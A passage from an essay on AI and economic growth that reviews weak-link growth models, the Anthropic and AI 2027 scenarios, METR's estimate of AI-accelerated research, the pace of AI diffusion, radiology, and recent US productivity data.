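Jones and Tonetti wanted to know how quickly the weak links might disappear. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in several American industries and estimate how much of each was automated in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of private business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, businesses automated about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did.

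They combined these figures with official productivity data and an elasticity of 0.3, and found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth since then, even if existing machines had kept improving just as fast.

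Jones and Tonetti then simulated one future in which automation continues as it has in business as a whole, and another in which the entire economy behaves like the computer industry.

| | Like business as a whole | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement, compared with people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
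| Feedback strength, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |

Growth explodes if Φ, which equals λ × *r* / (1 − φ), is above 1. In the slower scenario, Φ is just below 1, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the faster scenario, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

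*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a set of slides from May, presents newer model runs that raise growth in 2040 to 13 percent in the faster scenario. That scenario is a thought experiment, and its starting growth rate is about twice that of the actual American economy.

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) objects that the simulations give explosive growth under some assumptions and business as usual under others. The paper's own shortcut for Φ shows how sensitive the result is:

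Φ ≈ (0.5 + *x* / (1 − σ)) / 3,

where *x* is the percentage of human tasks that businesses automate each year. With *x* = 1.7 and σ = 0.3, Φ is about 1. Raising σ to 0.5, the value in Anthropic's scenarios, gives 1.3 and an eventual explosion. Halving *x* gives 0.57 and long-run growth of about 1.3 percent, lower than today's. Both changes are well within the range of reasonable disagreement, especially since *x* comes from a chatbot's reading of economic history.

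The simulations are more convincing about timing. Even when growth eventually explodes, the slow tasks delay it for decades. In the slower future, the paths with and without permanent human tasks look the same for about 75 years, so we could not tell in time from ordinary growth figures which path we were on.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the wider disagreement to weak links. The strongest reply to Jones and Tonetti is that they extend a trend that general-purpose AI would break. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts that robots will match a typical person at general labor around the end of this decade, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. The elasticity would then matter much less, because human labor would no longer be scarce and a factory could make more robots for whichever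 task was holding output back, though energy might still be scarce.

That reply's logic is right, since a shortage of workers can't limit an economy that doesn't need workers. The date is much harder to defend. In 2025, Meta's V-JEPA 2 still failed in 20 to 35 percent of its attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. Rewiring an old house, one of Jones and Tonetti's examples of a task that humans will still do for decades, is far more difficult.

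### Anthropic's three scenarios

Charles Jones also helped write the Anthropic Institute's scenarios for AI up to 2030. Korinek and colleagues use the same kind of production function, with an elasticity of 0.5, but let AI automate office and professional work much faster.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
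| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario shows that weak links and very fast growth can coexist for a few years, even without robots. But AI use would have to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, AI could help with 14 percent of the economy's tasks and people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

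Almost none of the growth comes from AI producing ideas. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. The effect is small because research budgets grow in line with GDP, physical work still slows research down, and extra research takes decades to have its full effect. New ideas also don't automate more work in the model, so Korinek and colleagues call their figure a likely lower bound.

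### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep improving very rapidly, but they list five assumptions that must all hold for this to bring double-digit economic growth in the next 10 to 15 years.

One objection to predictions of explosive growth is that automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy. Anthropic's scenarios assume that AI won't directly affect jobs outside offices and the professions by 2030. These jobs, which include construction, cooking and personal care, employ about 38 percent of American workers. Capable robots could automate this work. Explosive growth also may not require automating the whole economy, since growth in the GATE model passes 20 percent when AI has automated less than a third of tasks.

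Explosive growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap. They might instead spend their money on goods that depend on scarce land, or on services they value because a person provides them, such as live music. Baumol's cost disease would then hold growth down. The best reply is that GDP includes investment as well as household spending. Companies could keep buying more robots, chips and power plants even if households spent most of their income on such goods and services. Bayesian Investor makes a version of this argument, saying that Elon Musk's businesses will be able to expand without the tasks that AI can't do. But investors would still need some reason to want so many machines.

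Output can grow quickly only if firms invest to produce it and someone buys it. Unlike a million new workers, a million AI agents would have no wages to spend. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers' total income is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. Defenders of fast growth can answer that owners of capital will spend or invest this money, or that governments will tax it and give some to people who will. That is reasonable in the long run, but spending could fall short for years while millions of people look for new jobs. Korinek and colleagues leave this kind of slump out of their model.

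AI-driven cyberattacks could prevent explosive growth if they destroyed too much of what the economy produces. Jones points out that weak links make this worse, because damage to one link, such as the financial system, can stop everything that depends on it. But the attacks would have to be enormous to cancel out explosive growth. If an economy would otherwise have grown by 20 percent, it would still grow by 14 percent after losing 5 percent of its output to an attack. Government restrictions on AI in response to an attack might be a bigger danger to growth.

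The last assumption is that AI will automate research and make technology itself improve explosively. More evidence has appeared in 2026 for this assumption than for the others, and the best reply to doubts about it is that AI already seems to be speeding up research at one of the leading companies.

An outcome that requires five assumptions to hold can seem less likely than it is if the assumptions are treated as independent. If each had an independent 70 percent chance of being true, the chance of all five would be only 17 percent. But these assumptions aren't independent, because an AI that could automate research would probably also help design robots and find security flaws before attackers did. The chance of all five could therefore be much higher.

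### A 4 to 5 percent baseline and a bet

Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a much more reasonable baseline, though they stress that it isn't a forecast. At that rate, incomes would roughly double in 15 years, the same gain as from making half of all tasks free in the weak-link example. Growth would be two to three times its usual rate, so their view of AI is not pessimistic.

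Moll has also bet on the outcome. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the bettors agreed to on X in August. The optimists win if real American GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. A rebound from a deep recession won't count, because growth is measured from the previous peak. The bettors also agreed to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

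Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. Andrew Ho staked $100,000 against $25,000 from each of two other optimists, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At these four-to-one odds, the optimists come out ahead on average if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent, so they don't need to think it likely.

The bet tests a narrower claim than the essay makes. If growth reached 12 percent in 2032, Moll would win the bet, but the essay's claim that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely would look wrong. Explosive growth in 2036 would also come too late for MacAskill to win. Under Anthropic's extreme scenario, however, the optimists would probably win around the start of 2030.

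### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

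The figure is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. If so, Anthropic's progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, instead of about twice the old rate.

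*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published assessment and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports the conclusion.

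In an interview published in late November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's growing abilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That alone doesn't show that progress there has sped up. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more research every year just to maintain its rate of progress, and AI may be supplying the increase.

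The Anthropic evidence deserves more weight than a company's self-description, because METR took no payment for the work and had access to internal data. It makes the research loop much more plausible than it was when Acemoglu left it out in 2024. But it doesn't yet show that the loop will keep accelerating. Doubling a company's speed is a single jump, and an explosion would require each new generation of models to increase the speed again, by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

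### From faster AI research to faster growth

AI research could keep accelerating without speeding up economic growth. METR measured progress mostly on tasks with clear instructions and answers, and a model can improve quickly at these without becoming much more useful to a hospital.

The direct effect is also small, because software makes up only about 2 percent of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that making all software infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less with 0.3. If AI made all cognitive work, a third of GDP, infinitely productive, the gain would still be under 20 percent with an elasticity of 0.3. Like those in the two-task example, these figures exclude anything that replaced workers would add to output elsewhere.

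The indirect effect of faster research could be far larger, because it could produce AI that does more kinds of work, and each newly automated kind removes a weak link. Discovering how to make a robot reliable would raise growth more than making programming free. Anthropic's model leaves out this path from new ideas to further automation, so the tiny research effect it finds is little evidence of how strong the effect could be.

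Research in other fields also has weak links. Suppose a new medicine takes a year to design and eight years to test on patients. An AI that designs it in a week shortens the process by only about 11 percent. The AI could still speed up medicine considerably by choosing better candidates, since most drugs fail in trials, but nobody would know whether it had until the trials ended. In May 2026, AI Frontiers found that drug approvals were taking as long as before and that American patents per researcher showed no obvious jump.

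## AI as Normal Technology against AI 2027: how fast AI spreads

Two texts from April 2025 disagree about the importance of delays that better AI may not remove, such as drug trials. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. *AI 2027*, by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, top-ranked forecaster Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, human workers are obsolete by late 2029.

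### Four stages between an invention and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects, and they don't predict that it will stop improving. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. But they think a new method changes the economy only after four stages, each with its own speed limit. The examples in this table come from slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

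| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Hardware, cost and researchers' tendency to crowd around the same ideas |
| Product development | A code editor with AI | Making the product reliable in real conditions |
| Adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn a tool and change their habits |
| Reorganization | Extreme personalization of products | Changes to firms, laws and professional rules, which many people have to agree on |

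The second stage can fail even when a method works well in tests. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

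Learning from real use can also take years when mistakes are dangerous. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because companies could only safely expand road testing a little at a time. Many organizations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one.

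Reorganization is the least predictable stage. A hospital can't decide on its own that a diagnosis no longer needs a doctor's signature, even if its doctors can learn to use a chatbot in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

### From automated research to a robot economy

In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. The last column of this table shows how much faster its algorithms improve than they would without AI's help.

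| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automate much routine coding | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Run experiments almost as well as top experts | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Outperform the best human programmers | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Outperform every human AI researcher | 50 times |

In AI 2027's scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers in March 2027, each working 30 times as fast as a person. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without the AI workers, because the programmers must share a limited number of chips for their experiments. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithms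 makes overall progress about (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 times as fast.

In AI 2027, AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task by December 2027. In the ending where the companies keep racing, OpenBrain releases such a system to the public in 2028. The United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special economic zones where they waive most regulations. AI designs the factories and directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. That would be more than 20 times the rate in 2024, when the International Federation of Robotics counted about 540,000 new industrial robots worldwide.

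Institutions still matter in the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. Even in 2028, new medicines move through the American regulator at a speed they call "excruciatingly slow". The economy changes quickly because governments choose to remove the obstacles, so the scenario depends on a political prediction as well as a technical one.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, distinguishes two kinds of delay in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten. A shortage of computing power slows AI research, while construction times and regulations slow the automation of everything else. In *AI 2027*, AI research can advance rapidly before the factories are built.

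According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Narayanan and Kapoor think each round of AI progress has to wait until people widely use the results of the last one, because real use provides the feedback that AI needs. The opposing view is that AI trained on enough difficult programming and research would develop general skills, such as planning, that it could apply elsewhere with little feedback. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't settle which view is right, because a computer could check them without any feedback from patients or businesses.

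### Why factories waited 40 years for electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor take their main historical case from the economist Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David asked why American factories gained so little from electricity at first. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Their share passed half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

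A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. The machines had to stand close to the shafts, often on several floors, and the whole system had to run even if only one machine was in use. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

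The large gains came when manufacturers gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter, single-story factories, and stop one section for repairs without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still worked. David calculated that the spread of these motors could account for about half of the speed-up in manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s.

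In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The delay had shrunk over time, from more than a century for steamships to less than 20 years for personal computers and cellphones.

This supports people who expect AI to spread faster than electricity, but "adoption" here means that a technology has arrived in a country, however few people use it. By that measure, most countries adopted ChatGPT within months. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, while falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

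### Can AI help with its own adoption?

AI has two advantages over electric motors. It reaches people through phones, computers and networks they already have, and it can help install itself. AI Frontiers gives automating compliance work and streamlining regulatory approvals as examples. An agent could also write the code that connects a model to an insurer's 30-year-old database, a job that might otherwise wait years for a programmer.

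In a later guide to their essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that new AI now reaches users almost immediately, which they think is why AI seems to be spreading faster than earlier technologies. But having access to AI doesn't mean people use it. ChatGPT took two months to reach 100 million users and about another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

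That last example also shows how quickly a company can remove some obstacles. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically when to use a reasoning model, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything. Other obstacles need people to remove them, and OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models.

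New companies could also spread AI faster than old ones can reorganize. An accounting firm that starts with AI agents has no old workflow to redesign, and it doesn't need a factory. If it charges half as much, its competitors must adapt or lose their clients. This works less well where the law protects the existing arrangement. For example, a startup can't open a hospital without licensed doctors.

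### How much do people and firms use AI?

AI use looks nearly universal in some surveys and rare in others. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. About 4 percent said yes in the fall of 2023, and about 9 percent in mid-2025. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping, and the figure was about 17 percent around the end of 2025. In the consulting firm McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88 percent of respondents said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one function.

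The wording of the survey questions explains part of the gap, as the jump in the Census Bureau's figure shows. McKinsey's respondents also tend to come from large companies, where at least one person is almost certain to be using AI. The Census Bureau counts each business once, whatever its size, and most American businesses are small.

Suppose a town has 90 firms with 5 employees each and 10 firms with 500 each. If 10 percent of the small firms and half of the large ones use AI, then 14 percent of the town's firms use it, but those firms employ 2,545 of the town's 5,450 workers, or 47 percent. Neither figure shows how many of those workers use AI themselves. Surveys of workers can measure that, but they also count people who use a chatbot without telling their employer.

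AI use also varies widely by industry. In mid-2025, about a quarter of firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, told the Census Bureau that they used AI, roughly ten times the share among hotels and restaurants. Large firms were more likely to use AI than small ones, but only about 12 to 14 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it to produce goods or services. In May 2026, AI Frontiers still put adoption below 10 percent in most sectors.

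The time people spend using AI matters as much as the number of users. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. A year later, they found that about 37 percent of workers used it at work, for 5.7 percent of work hours. The average user at work therefore spent about 15 percent of their working time with it, or six hours in a 40-hour week.

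Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the common comparison with personal computers. About 20 percent of Americans used a PC three years after the first mass-market models, while about 40 percent used generative AI after two years. But a PC was expensive, and people who bought one probably used it a lot. Measured by hours of use, generative AI may have spread more slowly than the PC.

In an analysis done mostly in June 2026, Carollo and colleagues found that AI use was growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but was still low at most firms. The use of AI agents is harder to measure, because an agent can work all night on a task that an employee described in two minutes.

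### What the revenue shows

Revenue is a useful check on the surveys, since people rarely keep paying for something they don't use. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026. Superforecasters had expected it to reach $90 billion at the end of the year.

Both the revenue and the low use by firms can be right, because a few customers account for much of the spending. A software company that runs coding agents around the clock can spend more on AI than a thousand restaurants. Carollo and colleagues report that AI model developers already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Still, even if all $100 billion came from Americans, it would equal only about 0.3 percent of US GDP.

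More than a billion people use AI, a reach that would have been hard to imagine in 1882 for a technology only four years old. However, that number includes both people who ask for a recipe once a week and programmers who supervise ten agents all day. With so many users, access is no longer the main obstacle, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept.

### Why hospitals still hire radiologists

Radiology shows all the stages in one profession. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that machines would outperform them within five years. Schools were still training radiologists eight years later, according to CPSO Dialogue's *Health care has been slow to adopt Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

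Hinton's forecast was better about how accurately AI would read scans than about what would happen to radiologists' jobs. AI can now read many kinds of scan very well, but most tools detect only one or a few conditions on one type of image. A hospital would need dozens of them to cover a radiologist's daily work, and a tool may be less accurate on another hospital's scanners and patients.

Regulators have allowed many AI tools that assist doctors. According to City Journal, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved roughly 40 clinical AI systems a decade ago and has now approved more than 1,200. Most of them help doctors read scans. A tool that reads scans without a doctor has to meet a much higher standard, because no doctor is there to catch its mistakes. The European Union's AI Act classifies medical AI as high-risk, which adds further requirements.

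Liability discourages hospitals from using even good tools to save labor. The radiologist who signs a report is normally responsible for it, so a careful one will still examine every image. If the hospital lets the software decide instead, it isn't clear under American law who pays when the software misses a tumor.

The way insurers pay can also slow a tool's spread. They generally pay for a doctor's reading of a scan and nothing extra for software, so a hospital has to recover the software's cost some other way. Viz.ai's software, which spots signs of a stroke on brain scans and alerts a specialist, was an exception. The FDA authorized it in February 2018, but Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, didn't start paying hospitals extra for it until October 2020, at up to $1,040 per patient.

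Reading scans faster has a limited effect on staffing because radiologists have much other work, including talking to other doctors and performing procedures. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) cites a study in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, each radiologist could handle 1 / 0.82 = 1.22 times as many cases. If AI did all the interpreting, each could handle 1 / 0.64 = 1.56 times as many. Doctors may also order more scans when results come back sooner. Mousa reports that American training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025.

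This case strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of regulated work. It is weaker evidence about more general AI, because the narrow tools also lacked the technical ability to do most of the job. A system that could read any scan, write the full report and discuss it with the surgeon would create far more pressure to change the rules about approval, liability and payment.

### Where the two groups agree

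In July 2025, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. That November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect that workers will usually be able to move to other tasks and that industries will adopt AI gradually. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all.

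Both groups thought AI might saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. The policies they both support include more transparency from AI companies, independent audits and keeping AI away from control of critical systems. They think faster diffusion is generally good, but that secretly accelerating AI research is dangerous.

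The two groups still disagree about the path to strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think developing it would take years of feedback from the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think companies could build it largely inside their own data centers, probably within a decade.

### How their forecasts have changed

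The *AI 2027* group has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. It considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but its members' median forecasts were later, as often happens when forecasters see a small chance of very long delays. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 and Thomas Larsen's from 2031 to 2033.

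The group's forecasts moved closer again in 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

The group explained its newest method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at leading companies twice as productive, and that the gain, measured as the productivity multiplier minus 1, doubles every five months. He estimates that an automated coder would correspond to a multiplier of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. If AI currently made programmers only 1.04 times as productive, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible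 value, it would take about 44 months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the current productivity gain, which researchers have struggled to measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor stood by their thesis in May 2026, repeating that products, workflows and regulation will slow AI's effect on jobs. They added that misuse can spread faster than useful work, since an attacker doesn't need to reorganize a company first. They also accepted that there was growing evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help. Their example was Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for $917, though they criticized Google for not releasing the code or the thousands of lines of instructions. In 2025, they had acknowledged that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself.

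### Which predictions have held up?

The slow uptake by firms is consistent with both texts. In *AI 2027* the economy changes radically only in 2028, after superhuman AI exists, so low use in most industries in 2026 isn't evidence against it. Rapid progress in the laboratory doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor either, because they said their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved.

*AI 2027* has predicted the progress of AI itself well. It said that AI in early 2026 would be excellent at coding but bad at video games it had never played, and in March 2026 the leading models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games. It also predicted that AI would roughly double the speed of research on algorithms by the end of 2026. This is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, although METR measured overall progress on well-specified tasks. Kokotajlo's group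 estimates that progress is 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario, but the group graded its own work and chose which measures to include, so that range deserves some caution.

The scenario underestimated revenue, giving the leading company $35 billion for 2026. Todd's total implies that the larger of OpenAI and Anthropic had annualized revenue of at least $50 billion by July. The scenario's political forecasts were worse. It has China begin merging its AI companies into one national project in mid-2026, which has not happened, and the group calls its forecast of how prominent AI would be in public opinion its biggest error. The political errors matter because the later chapters depend on governments acting quickly to create the robot economy. Lifland acknowledged in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true.

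Narayanan and Kapoor have been right so far about regulated work and about the gap between access to AI and heavy use of it. They also thought AI's impact on real software engineering appeared modest. That view is out of date, at least at the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. Software has few of the obstacles they describe, since programmers can test the results immediately and don't need a regulator's permission for most changes.

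In November 2025, the two groups jointly expected that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, that forecast proved too cautious within about a year, because AI models settled long-open problems in 2026.

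## What US productivity and employment data show so far

If AI were already changing the whole US economy, official statistics on output, hours and jobs should show it. In November 2026, Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, published a paper looking for such effects. They found small effects on productivity and employment so far, but a surge in data center investment and increases in memory chip and software prices large enough to push up overall inflation. They still think AI will probably bring large and lasting productivity gains, and that most of the change in the labor market is yet to come.

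US labor productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Carollo and colleagues attribute the faster growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI. The timing supports their explanation, because ChatGPT came out three years into the faster period, and a year after that only about 4 percent of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI.

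Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, so they could not include the strongest recent figure. In the third quarter, labor productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020. That is how much it would rise if the quarter's pace lasted a year, and the actual rise over the three months was about 1.2 percent. These figures can change considerably as better data arrive, and the bureau had first put the rate at 3.6 percent. Over the full year to the third quarter, productivity rose by 2.4 percent, barely more than the average since 2019.

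### Why the same figures support opposite readings

Growth in labor productivity is roughly growth in output minus growth in hours worked, so it rises when firms produce more with the same work or the same amount with less. In February 2026, the government cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, although the economy had kept growing. Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that Erik Brynjolfsson concluded productivity had risen by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He thought AI was starting to raise productivity, but said it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend.

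This optimism rested partly on forecasters' estimate that GDP was growing at a 3.7 percent rate in the last quarter of 2025. Later data put the growth of business output, a somewhat narrower measure, at only 2.2 percent.

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey saw almost no sign of a productivity boom. He used a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder, as when a bakery's staff rush through a busy week and make more bread per hour without finding a better way to bake. By this measure, productivity grew by 0.2 percent over 2025.

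The series Frey calls labor productivity is total factor productivity (TFP), which excludes the effect of giving workers more equipment. This matters for AI because a company that buys servers can raise its labor productivity without raising TFP.

The series is also very noisy, so one year of it is weak evidence for either side. The latest update of the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) shows a fall of 0.42 percent over the year to mid-2026, with quarterly rates ranging from +2.35 to −2.19 percent. Taken literally, the fall means that American businesses got slightly worse at turning labor and equipment into output during a year of rapid progress in AI.

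Longer averages are more useful. The figures in this table come from Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*.

| Growth per year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| TFP, adjusted for effort | 2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Labor productivity growth has risen by one percentage point since 2023, but total factor productivity (TFP) growth has risen by only 0.2 points. Much of the difference comes from investing more and using workers and machines more intensively. Optimists can accurately cite the labor productivity figure, and skeptics the TFP figure.

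A statistical model gives similarly mixed results. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster estimated a 57 percent chance, based on labor productivity, that the economy had entered a long period of high growth by the end of 2025. Based on TFP, the chance was 21 percent. When they gave the model only the data up to 1997, its results were also inconclusive, although the computer boom had already begun. The current results could therefore reflect either the early stages of a boom or the absence of one.

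Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, takes a position in between. He told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, in July 2026 that AI perhaps accounted for about half a percentage point of the roughly 14 percent growth in productivity since 2019. If capital's share of income is one third, that corresponds to a TFP gain of about 0.33 percent, so AI would already have delivered half of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. Furman expects productivity growth to settle at around 2.5 percent a year, far below the explosive growth some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

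### Did firms simply stop hoarding workers?

In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Philip Luck proposes a different cause for the pickup in productivity. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. When they later let their workforces shrink relative to output, output per hour rose without any new technology.

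Luck's best evidence is that the industries that had kept the most surplus workers slowed their growth in hours the most after 2022. None of six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries slowed the most. The pickup in productivity growth also looks different from the 1990s boom, when output growth rose to about 5 percent a year. This time output growth has barely changed since before the pandemic, while growth in labor has slowed.

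However, the industry data on productivity end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks. Firms can shed surplus workers only once, so this explanation for fast productivity growth becomes less convincing each year the growth continues. In the third quarter of 2026, hours did not change, so all productivity growth came from higher output. Several more quarters like that would make the pattern look much more like the 1990s.

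Li's comparison of industries includes 2025 and gives a mixed result. AI use is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. Professional services now contribute more to productivity growth than before the pandemic, but the other three don't.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that an important technology may do little for measured productivity at first. Before a firm can use AI well, it has to retrain its staff, organize its data and redesign its work. This is a kind of investment, but official statistics count the hours spent on it and mostly leave out the result.

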